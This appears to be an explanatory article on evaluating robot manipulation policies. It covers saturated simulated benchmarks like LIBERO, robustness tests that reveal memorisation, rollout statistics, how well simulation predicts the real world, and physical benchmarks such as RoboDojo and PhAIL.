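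He illustrates the limits of pretraining with two of his own projects. In the first, a robot that had learned to grasp had to avoid obstacles that were not in its training data. The researchers steered its movements while it worked, without retraining it. Gentle steering did not move the arm far enough, while strong steering produced movements that no longer made sense. Steering could only adjust movements the robot already knew. In the second, researchers used recordings of everyday human activities to help a surgical robot learn. This worked only when the everyday movements had enough in common with the surgical ones.

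These examples show that a fixed policy can lack the movements a new situation requires, but pretraining may not always leave such gaps. Jin acknowledges that both projects used small models, and a larger model might already be able to get around the obstacle. Jin replies that nobody knows how much robot data would be enough, and that real situations vary without limit. This is a good reason to expect some gaps, but a robot could be very useful without being able to handle everything.

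The same problem can limit RL. GR-RL's extra network mostly chooses among movements that its VLA can already produce, so practice may not help much if the right movement is missing. Human corrections can supply that movement, but then the new ability comes from a person. Jin's argument is therefore strongest as a case for robots that explore more widely than these systems do, but wider exploration brings back the problems of broken objects and rare rewards.

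Levine and Jin agree that robots should learn from the work they do. They differ mainly on how much remains to be invented. Levine thinks researchers already have roughly the right pieces and need to combine them, although he says this can be as hard as finding new ideas. Jin presents getting robots to improve through experience as an open research problem.

Levine's timetable also depends on how soon robots can work without human help. If each of 100,000 working robots needed a person's attention for 15 minutes an hour, the fleet would need 25,000 people at any one time. At one minute an hour, it would need about 1,700. A company could expand much faster if its robots learned to reset their own work and recognise their own mistakes, even if they got no better at the work.

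## What simulated benchmarks measure

At the rate assumed earlier, one physical robot would need about three and a half days to attempt a one-minute task 2,000 times. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) completed 2,000 simulated attempts in about 18 minutes by running 50 copies of a simulator in parallel. Physical tests are also hard to repeat because nobody can put every object back in exactly the same place. Researchers therefore often compare policies on simulated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can score.

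### How LIBERO works

LIBERO, released in 2023, is the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action (VLA) models. In it, a simulated robot arm does short household jobs, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The standard test has four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where the objects are, the Object suite varies which object to move, the Goal suite varies what to do, and the Long suite combines several steps in each task.

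Developers train a policy on recorded demonstrations of these tasks. They run 50 rollouts of each task, or 2,000 in total, with the objects in very slightly different positions each time. A program checks whether the robot reaches the goal, such as getting the bottle into the basket, before time runs out, so every rollout either succeeds or fails. The headline score is the average success rate.

LIBERO was introduced as a test of whether robots that keep learning can transfer knowledge between tasks. Experiments in which physical robots practice tasks have left a similar question open. But VLA developers usually train and test on the same LIBERO tasks, so a high score does not show that learning one task helped with another.

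### Scores near the ceiling

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a review of 582 papers that is not yet peer-reviewed, reports that several recent models average over 98 per cent on LIBERO. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on policies that also predict how the scene will change, gave 98.6 per cent as the best reported result. Scores this high leave little room to show progress, since a policy that failed half as often as one at 98 per cent would score only one point higher.

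Other benchmarks cover longer or more varied tasks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 40 short tasks for one arm, in four suites | 98.6%, cited by *ΔWAM* |
| CALVIN | Chains of five subtasks, in a scene not used for training | 4.30 subtasks out of 5, in a re-run by Choi and colleagues |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Tasks for two arms, in heavily randomised scenes | Not found |
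| BEHAVIOR-1K | 1,000 household activities, many with long chains of steps | Not found |
| RoboCasa | 100 everyday tasks in 120 simulated kitchens | About 40–55% for strong models |

CALVIN's score is the average number of subtasks, out of five, that a policy completes before its first failure. If every subtask were equally hard, a policy that succeeded at each one 95 per cent of the time would average 4.30 and finish all five in 77 per cent of its attempts. CALVIN is therefore also nearing its ceiling. RoboCasa's much lower scores suggest that LIBERO is saturated because its tasks are easy and familiar, and that household manipulation in general is far from solved.

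### What happens when the scene changes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to LIBERO's scenes and tested ten published policies on the results. These are the success rates of three of them, in per cent:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Camera moved | 15.8 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 36.7 |
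| Instruction rewritten | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Different lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Different background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Noisy images | 79.4 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4 | 77.1 | 76.5 |

The large drop after moving the camera may only show that the policies' training was narrow, since a policy trained with one fixed camera didn't have to infer the camera's position. The drop doesn't prove that the policies memorised their movements.

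Fei and colleagues' other tests are better evidence of memorising. Adding distracting objects made little difference to several policies, but moving the target object greatly reduced their success. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the task had always been to fetch alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to fetch the soup. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one.

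Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found similar behaviour. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the bottle. Policies that scored above 90 per cent on LIBERO fell to zero in some tests with moved objects or altered tasks. On the Goal suite with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while π0 and OpenVLA scored zero. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when asked to do one after the other.

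LIBERO makes this kind of memorising easy. It averages only 2.6 tasks per scene, so the scene is often enough to identify the task, and a policy can do well by learning where to reach when a particular table appears.

Further training with RL did not remove the shortcut. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT after such training, and the two policies' scores differ by less than three points in every row of the table. This is only one comparison, but we would expect this result if the robot practised in the original scenes. It would probably have to practise with moved cameras to become robust to them, as in domain randomisation.

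Newer policies handle these changes much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a policy that scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without further training. The policy in *ΔWAM* scored 98.2 and 87.8 per cent on the same two benchmarks. When the arm started in a different pose, it scored 96.2 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for π0. This looks like real progress, although developers now know which seven changes to prepare for.

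*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the changes instead of making them one at a time. Level 1 shifts the objects slightly and Level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 also swaps objects around, Level 4 adds unfamiliar objects and colours, and Level 5 rewords the instructions. The best policy, π0.5, scored 65.2 per cent at Level 1, then 53.2, 36.0, 24.1 and 18.0 at Levels 2 to 5. On average across the five policies, swapping objects around lowered scores the most (12.7 points) and rewording the instructions lowered them the least (about 3).

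The fall from 65.2 to 18.0 is a fair measure of how much the changes matter, but the gap between 98 and 65.2 is not, because all the policies were retrained on the benchmark's own demonstrations, about four per task, and had only 10 per cent more time than people took on average.

LIBERO-X also reports results for a copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 LIBERO-Plus recordings. It scored 0.9 per cent at Level 1, compared with 29.0 per cent for a copy trained on LIBERO-X's 2,520 demonstrations. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of the LIBERO-X data. That is plausible, but the second copy was also trained on data made for that benchmark.

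### Shared simulators, fixed tasks and different code

In most benchmarks, the training data and the test come from the same simulator. Wang and colleagues' survey of robot datasets lists LIBERO, CALVIN and BEHAVIOR-1K among the benchmarks that developers also use for fine-tuning. A policy can then learn the simulator's particular colours, textures and contact physics, which helps on the test but not with real objects. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change the scenes but keep the simulator, so a policy could score perfectly on them and still rely on features specific to that simulator.

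A fixed list of tasks also becomes less useful as developers improve their scores on it. As NVIDIA points out, once every system scores above 90 per cent, the benchmark can no longer show which is more capable. Few developers guard against this by using several benchmarks. Choi and colleagues collected published results for more than 500 models and found that 81 per cent had results on only one benchmark.

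Research groups also run the same benchmark differently. The LIBERO-PRO paper used 50 rollouts per task, while *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 20. *RoboSeed* tested all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, while *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a 15 per cent sample. Some papers average results over four LIBERO suites and others over five.

Small differences in code can matter even more. A policy needs the position of the robot's arm as input, and LIBERO provides it in more than one form. When Choi and colleagues gave the policy X-VLA the wrong form, its success rate fell from 97.8 to 42 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Long suite fell from 95 to 56 per cent because two programs represented the same gripper rotation with different angles. The researchers found these errors only by comparing their code with the original step by step. A low score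 for a rival's policy may therefore mean it was set up incorrectly.

After these corrections, Choi and colleagues reproduced most of the published scores they checked, including all six LIBERO results to within about two points. The scores therefore seem to be genuine measurements, even if they measure something narrow.

### How many rollouts are enough

A success rate is only an estimate, because a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the long run may do better or worse in a particular test. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a policy succeeds in k of n rollouts, the limits of the 95 per cent interval, p_L and p_U, satisfy

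$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where X is the number of successes in n rollouts. A policy whose true rate was p_L would do this well or better only 2.5 per cent of the time. One whose true rate was p_U would do this badly or worse only 2.5 per cent of the time.

NVIDIA calculates the interval for an observed success rate of 90 per cent. It runs from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent with 70 rollouts, and from 88.0 to 91.8 per cent with 1,030. Almost 15 times as many rollouts make the interval only about a quarter as wide, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rollouts.

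Comparing two policies takes more rollouts than measuring one, because chance affects both scores. If one policy scores 93 per cent and another 90 after 70 rollouts each, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so the three-point lead is very weak evidence that the first policy is better. With 1,030 rollouts each, the margin is about 2.4 points, and the same lead is just large enough to be convincing.

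When two policies each succeed in about 98 per cent of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points. The scores of 98.6 and 98.2 per cent in *ΔWAM* are therefore too close to show which policy is better. A two-point gap would be hard to explain by chance in the rollouts, but it could come from differences in code or training runs.

Developers can also mislead themselves by choosing the best of several results. If a laboratory runs 70 rollouts of each of ten saved versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 90 per cent, the highest score will average about 95 per cent. To get a fair estimate, the laboratory has to test the chosen version again on new rollouts.

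Researchers can learn more from each rollout by testing two policies on the same starting scenes and counting the scenes where only one succeeds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* does this for a new training method and a baseline. With the camera moved, only the policy trained with the new method succeeded in 71 scenes, and only the baseline succeeded in 9. If the two were equally good, the split would be close to 40 and 40, so this is strong evidence for the new method. When the researchers applied the method to another model, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

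More rollouts cannot make up for a lack of different tasks. LIBERO's 2,000 rollouts cover only 40 tasks, so a narrow confidence interval means the success rate is precise for those tasks. Repeating the salad dressing task would not show whether the policy can open a jar.

According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, only 16.7 per cent of papers report confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. The share was 33.3 per cent in 2023, 11.0 per cent in 2025 and 19.5 per cent in the first five months of 2026. Many claims that one policy beats another by a point or two are therefore unproven, though not necessarily wrong.

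### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, an early attempt to make simulated scores predict real ones. It recreates specific physical robot set-ups in simulation, using backgrounds from real photographs. Researchers run policies trained on real data in both the simulated and physical set-ups and compare the scores.

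They commonly use two measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 when real and simulated scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), penalises a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order:

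$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\left(|R_i - R_j| \cdot w_{ij}\right)$$

Here N is the number of policies, R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and w_ij is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90, 88 and 40 per cent. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is only 1.3 points, because choosing the wrong one lowers the real success rate by just 2 points. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is 32 points.

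SIMPLER's scores correlated strongly with scores from real robots on its original set-ups. But *AutoEval* (2025), which tests real robots automatically, reports that SIMPLER's scores matched human-run tests less closely than AutoEval's did. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that SIMPLER does not predict the performance of recent general-purpose policies well. Most of these policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, and SIMPLER's pasted background photograph cannot change correctly as that camera moves.

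PolaRiS instead builds a three-dimensional copy of the scene from a two-to-five-minute video. A physics simulator calculates how things move, while the reconstruction supplies realistic images from any angle. Jain and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores, and 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. A little extra training on simulated demonstrations from other scenes made the predictions much better, apparently because it familiarized the policies with simulated images. Jain and colleagues also tried video world models as simulators, but the publicly available ones could not model physical contact reliably enough.

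Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated without being equal. If a simulator exactly halved every policy's real success rate, the Pearson correlation would be 1. The simulator would be useful for choosing between policies but would underestimate how often each one works.

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* concludes that simulated scores can predict real-world scores if researchers calibrate the simulator to the particular robot, cameras and tasks. It reports only a weak correlation for standard benchmarks such as LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboCasa, which their designers did not calibrate this way. This conclusion seems right. PolaRiS shows that simulation can be a good test for physical robots, but a score of 98 per cent on LIBERO reveals very little about how a robot would perform in a kitchen.

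### Training on real data and testing in simulation

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, addresses several of these weaknesses. The five policies train only on real recordings from DROID, so they cannot have memorised the simulator. They attempt 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a small red cup in a bin. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time, and π0 succeeded 5.0 per cent.

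A version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO scored 97.7 per cent when Choi and colleagues tested it. Much of the difference from the 28 per cent on RoboLab probably comes from training in the same scenes used for the test, although RoboLab's tasks are also different. The RoboLab score may understate what π0.5 can do on a real robot, because simulated images still look somewhat unlike the real ones it trained on.

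RoboLab also gives partial credit. On the most complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time but earned an average of 0.44 out of 1, so it often completed part of the job. With vaguer instructions, its overall success rate fell from 28.0 to 15.3 per cent. Success rates can also miss mistakes. In one rollout, a robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin as instructed, then added an orange, and the program still counted this as a success.

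A language model can propose new scenes and tasks to keep the task list from becoming outdated. The simulator lets each scene settle under gravity, and if an object moves too far, the language model tries again. This should slow saturation, but scores from different versions of the list will not be directly comparable.

Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab and RoboArena ranked four policies in the same order, though the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.68. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree about 4 per cent of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but these policies had very different scores, and policies with similar scores are harder to rank.

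NVIDIA runs all the tests for RoboLab's public ranking itself, according to the robotics blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* This stops developers from submitting inflated results, but it also limits how many policies are ranked. NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was in first place. The policy may deserve that position, and other groups can check because the benchmark's code is public.

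RoboLab's tasks mainly involve moving rigid objects on a table. Few involve cloth, cables or careful control of force, which simulators model poorly. A policy could therefore get a perfect score on RoboLab and still be unable to fold a shirt or plug in a lamp.

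## What tests on physical robots show

Only a test on a real robot can show whether a policy can fold a real shirt. Policies score much lower in the physical tests published in 2026 than they do on LIBERO. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten specialised policies on physical robots, and the best completed about one attempt in eight. People teleoperating the same robots completed every attempt.

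### Why physical testing is slow

Physical tests, like physical training, need a reset after every attempt, and robots can overheat. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the start-up Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials of the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots. If its staff worked eight-hour days and used all six robots throughout, each trial took about 27 minutes of robot time.

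Careful organisation can make testing much faster. Chen and colleagues ran 180 trials of π0.5 in 3.4 hours, or just over a minute per trial, including resets. They mounted the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions. Before each trial, a screen showed a transparent picture of the correct layout over the live camera image, so the evaluator could see where each object belonged. Part of the difference in speed from Pantograph probably comes from the models, since large general-purpose models usually take longer to choose an action.

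Comparing two policies with similar success rates takes a long time, even at a minute per trial. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, calculates that reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials. Those 1,200 to 3,000 trials would take 22 to 56 hours at RoboDojo's pace and 11 to 28 days at Pantograph's. Developers rarely run this many trials. The 13 well-known papers on robot policies that Arkhangelskiy surveyed typically used 10 to 20 trials per task, and none reported confidence intervals.

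Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to include. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually high-friction carpet, so the company bought many carpets. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. A benchmark could easily have counted those shutdowns as policy failures.

### Comparing policies two at a time

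RoboArena, the physical benchmark that ranked four policies in the same order as RoboLab, relies on volunteers. A volunteer runs two policies on the same task and judges which did better. The results become Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. In the usual version, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the two policies' ratings. A policy with a lead of 100 points should therefore win 64 per cent of comparisons. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Thirty policies form 435 pairs, so this saves a lot of robot time. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* adds that taking tasks from many people makes it harder for developers to tune a policy to the test.

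However, an Elo rating only measures how a policy performs relative to other policies. A policy that fails nine times out of ten can rank first if the others fail more often.

RoboChallenge uses 30 fixed tasks instead, such as placing objects and using tools, and developers can test their policies on its robots remotely. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, led its ranking with a success rate of 50.33 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). It was ahead of π0.5 and the only model above 50 per cent. A success rate on fixed tasks is easier to interpret than an Elo rating, but developers can prepare for tasks they know in advance. Arkhangelskiy points out that neither benchmark reports confidence intervals for its rankings.

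### How policies compare with a teleoperator

Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark, PhAIL, measures speed as well as success. The robotics company Positronic runs it with partners including Nebius, a cloud computing company. A robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, much as a warehouse robot picks orders. Arkhangelskiy trained four models on the same 449 demonstrations, which last about 13 hours, using each model's default training settings. None of the models could do the task without this training.

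A scheduler chooses at random which model runs next. The operator doesn't know which model is running and can intervene only to stop the robot for safety. Testing all the models in the same session matters because small changes in the set-up can affect results more than the choice of model does. Moving the camera and bins from the same side to opposite sides, for example, changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

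People steering the same arm provide the standard of comparison. The main measure is the average time per item, with a limit of 240 seconds:

$$\text{average time} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(T,\ 240)\right]$$

Here T is the number of seconds the robot takes to move one item, and it is infinite if the robot drops the item and never recovers it. If a robot moves two items in 10 and 20 seconds and loses a third, its average is (10 + 20 + 240) / 3 = 90 seconds. These are the results from May 2026:

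| | Average time per item | Speed relative to teleoperation | Episodes with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teleoperator | 10.5 s | 100% | Not given |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best models therefore took about seven times as long as a teleoperator, partly because they lost some items. π0.5 moved 47 per cent of items within 30 seconds and GR00T moved 51 per cent. Someone using their own hands would be much faster than a teleoperator. Arkhangelskiy gives a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably by hand, which would mean the best models took almost thirty times as long.

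The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. π0.5 leads on relative speed and GR00T on items moved within 30 seconds. ACT, a small model without the broad training of the other two, has the best chance of beating the teleoperator's time on a randomly chosen item, at 13 per cent. It is often quick but tends to lose items.

Arkhangelskiy compares policies' full distributions of completion times to tell them apart with fewer trials. For each object, he plots the share of items each policy has moved over time and measures the largest gap between two policies' curves. With 25 to 30 trials per object, this usually distinguished ACT from π0.5 and from GR00T, while success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not. About 35 trials per object were still not enough to distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. PhAIL covers only one arm and one kind of task, so its ranking might not hold for other work.

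### RoboDojo's simulated tests

RoboDojo covers far more kinds of task, with 42 in simulation and 18 on physical robots. Chen and colleagues trained and tested 30 policies on the simulated tasks, which they divide into five abilities. Each policy had 100 demonstrations of each training task and 50 attempts at each test, and most results average three separate training runs. The score gives partial credit out of 100. These were the best results on 3 July 2026:

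| Ability | What the tasks require | Best policy | Success | Score | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Coping with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects | Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 14.1 | 87.8% |
| Precision | Accurate movement, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | X-VLA | 12.0% | 18.3 | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | Many dependent steps, such as sorting several objects | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 14.9% | 25.7 | 74.3% |
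| Memory | Using information that is no longer visible | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 12.1% | 13.4 | 74.3% |
| Open | Following new instructions that recombine trained skills | π0.5 | 1.7% | 2.0 | 79.8% |
| Average of all five | | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | 13.1 | 76.0% |

The human results come from three experts, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, who steered the simulated robot with virtual reality equipment. They failed about a quarter of the time, so the tasks are hard, but they still did almost nine times as well as the best policy.

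Policies were weakest by far on the Open tasks, which have no demonstrations of their own. In one, the robot has to pick up whatever object the instruction names. The training data contain plenty of grasping, so a policy that had learned to grasp in general should do well. Success below 2 per cent suggests that these policies learned only to grasp particular objects in particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra later briefly led the simulated ranking, so the weakness may be limited to specialised policies.

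Half of the attempts at the Generalisation tasks used familiar-looking scenes and half used randomised ones, with up to 25 distracting objects. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 22.0 in familiar scenes to 1.6 in randomised ones. The score of Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training on three-dimensional structure, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. The extra training seems to help, but Spatial Forcing still lost two thirds of its score.

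Policies often failed at precise tasks because they did not detect their own mistakes. In a task with a key, many failed to pass the key from one gripper to the other or to line it up with the lock, but continued with the insertion anyway.

OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1 per cent on LIBERO but succeeded in only 0.02 per cent of attempts on RoboDojo, partly because RoboDojo's tasks are much harder.

### RoboDojo's physical tests

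The physical tests use three models of two-armed robot, with six tasks for each. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies on 100 demonstrations per task and gave each policy ten attempts. Three people scored every attempt without knowing which policy they were watching.

π0.5 did best, with a success rate of 12.8 per cent and a partial-credit score of 22.9. InternVLA-A1 came next, at 7.2 per cent and 12.0, followed by GalaxeaVLA at 4.4 per cent and 9.0. No other policy succeeded in more than 4 per cent of attempts. One of them, DM0, never succeeded, and moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely.

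Success rates varied widely between tasks. π0.5 stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten and stood bottles upright in five, but it never plugged in a charger. On six of the 18 tasks, none of the ten policies succeeded in 100 combined attempts. These were making bread, plugging in the charger, sorting objects, hanging up mugs, sweeping blocks and putting the cap on a pen.

Chen and colleagues repeated the whole physical test three times for three of the policies. The overall success rates barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. Results for single tasks varied much more, as expected with ten attempts per task.

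The simulated results predicted the physical ones only roughly. Across the ten policies tested both ways, the rank correlation was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. InternVLA-A1, for example, ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on physical robots. Some disagreement is expected because the two tests used different tasks. The top two policies in simulation were not tested on physical robots, so existing policies may be able to do better than 12.8 per cent.

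Results can differ even more between two physical benchmarks. Spirit v1.5 beat π0.5 on RoboChallenge in January but succeeded only once in 180 attempts on RoboDojo, where π0.5 succeeded 23 times. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues trained all the policies themselves, whereas a company that enters its own model can tune it. First place on one physical benchmark is weak evidence that a policy is the best in general.

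RoboDojo's low scores also seem hard to reconcile with the 99 per cent that Generalist reports for GEN-1 on packing phones and similar jobs. The amount of robot data per task does not explain the difference, because RoboDojo provides about one hour of physical demonstrations per task, the same amount Generalist says it used. Possible explanations include GEN-1's half a million hours of earlier training, easier tasks, and more careful tuning. Generalist could help settle this by entering GEN-1 in RoboDojo.

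### What robots do outside the laboratory

Benchmarks show how policies perform on tasks that researchers chose. A review for the research organisation Epoch AI instead asked how close robots are to doing useful jobs. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 tasks in February, considering only robots that act without human control and choosing the best robot for each task:

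| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Picking items of varying weight and fragility | None | Inspecting things underwater |
| Pilot | None | None | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom | None |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the rubbish | None |
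| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |

The grades are judgements, and the evidence behind them often comes from companies' own demonstrations. For warehouse picking, Rivière and Denain rely on interviews with roboticists, who put reliability above 99 per cent. Some tasks also fall between two stages. Dyna Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but laundry as a whole remains at the laboratory stage because no company has deployed a robot that handles the full range of ordinary clothes.

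Navigation is furthest ahead because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course as it crosses a room, but not as it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Handling objects in a home is harder because it requires precision and the home isn't designed around the robot.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. A robot that works 20 hours a day can be two and a half times slower than a person and still match an eight-hour shift. A robot seven times slower, as in PhAIL, would do only about a third as much as the person. Slowness could matter less for a household robot, which could work while its owner was out.

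Lack of transfer to new objects, places and tasks has been identified as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. This kind of limitation is acceptable in a warehouse but not in a home, where people don't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new saucepans.

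This diagnosis fits how quickly robots have learned individual tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the Robot Olympics, a list of difficult tasks, admits that he badly underestimated robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times. The company's average success rate across the Olympic tasks was about 52 per cent. Robots can evidently learn a surprising range of skills from enough demonstrations, but a home presents more situations than anyone can demonstrate.

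Broad training is the most promising route to transfer. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with specialist models in 1,800 physical rollouts and 47,000 simulated ones. After further training on each task, the broad model did at least as well as the specialist models on nearly every task. This is unusually thorough evidence that broad training helps a robot learn a task, although the robot still needed data for that task.

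### What has changed since February

Some of these grades already need qualifying. No robot had tried to assemble a PC when Rivière and Denain wrote, but in June NVIDIA showed robots that pushed graphics cards into motherboard slots and cut zip ties. Coding agents wrote the control programs and improved them through trials on the robots. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports a success rate of 99 per cent, but the robots had up to eight attempts at each subtask. If the attempts were independent, a 44 per cent chance of success on each would produce that figure. Graphics cards are also rigid, while the cables in the original task bend and twist. The result is progress towards PC assembly, but the cabling task probably still belongs in the same category.

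The newer evidence on inserting small objects is mixed. Dyna Robotics reports 90 per cent success at turning a key in a lockbox, while none of the ten policies in RoboDojo could plug in a charger. Dyna tested its own model on its own task, so a higher grade would need evidence that the skill works on unfamiliar locks.

Package sorting may have deserved a higher grade from the start. Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial deployment, but Ambi Robotics' robots had already sorted more than 100 million packages. However, these robots are purpose-built, and the review describes a broader job that includes turning packages to expose their barcodes and spreading out soft ones.

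The most encouraging later result on transfer is π0.7, which folded shirts with a robot for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data. In RoboDojo, however, most policies lost more than half their score when the scene changed. Together, these results suggest that transfer has improved in the best systems but is still unreliable.

### The robot that outran people

In August 2026, a robot broke the human world record for 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a superhuman result in the narrow sense. But according to Understanding Robots, the racing robots ran into a barrier after the finish instead of slowing down as a person would, and one caught fire.

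The race is scored only on time to the finish line, so a team has little reason to teach its robot to stop. A human sprinter can stop without special training because running is one use of a more general ability to control the body. The robots evidently lacked that ability, or at least could not use it at that speed. Legged robots commonly learn to move by RL in simulation, so the record may also be a success for that method, but it is not evidence that the winner could do anything useful with its hands.

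The Games included many other events, from football to assembling power tools. Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Center for Technology & Statecraft, considers the Games probably the most comprehensive test so far of what humanoid bodies can do. They may therefore be most informative about hardware. If better AI models arrive, robots that can already run and jump will not need stronger motors to use them.

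### What nobody measures yet

Existing tests cover few tasks. The independent evaluator Robocurve uses six, RoboDojo's physical test uses 18 and RoboChallenge uses 30, while tests of language models often contain hundreds or thousands of questions. With so few tasks, adding or removing a handful can change which policy ranks first. Developers also often train robots for particular jobs, so a robot's success at folding towels is weak evidence that it can clear a table.

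The leading American companies' models have also had almost no independent testing. Most American entries on RoboDojo come from organisations that publish their models, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Physical Intelligence is the main robotics start-up to have released a model, π0.5, but that model dates from 2025, and the company has since announced better ones. Outsiders know Generalist's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1 mainly through videos and blog posts. The best independently measured results may therefore be well below what the strongest current systems can do.

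RoboDojo lets companies test a model without revealing it, but its verified ranking requires them to publish the trained model and code. Publication makes the results much easier to check, but it also gives a company with a valuable secret model a good reason to stay out of the ranking. Private models could be tested fairly if an independent group chose the tasks, ran the robots and published every result.

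Robotics has no single measure of progress over time. Researchers can combine many language model benchmarks into one index because the scores tend to rise together. Understanding Robots attributes this partly to the leading developers pursuing the same abilities, mainly coding and work as agents. Robot policies differ more in their strengths. For example, X-VLA had the best precision in RoboDojo's simulated tests but succeeded at memory tasks less than a third as often as the leader.

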